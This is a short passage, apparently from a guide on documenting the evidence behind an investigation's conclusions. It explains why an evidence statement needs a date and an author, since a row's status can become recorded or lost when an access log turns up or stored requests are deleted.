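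The statement should also have a date and an author, because its marks can change. If the owner of the documentation server finds an access log, that row becomes recorded and the fifth conclusion may be settled. If the operator deletes the stored requests on schedule, the first row becomes lost, and later readers must rely on the author's account of what they contained.
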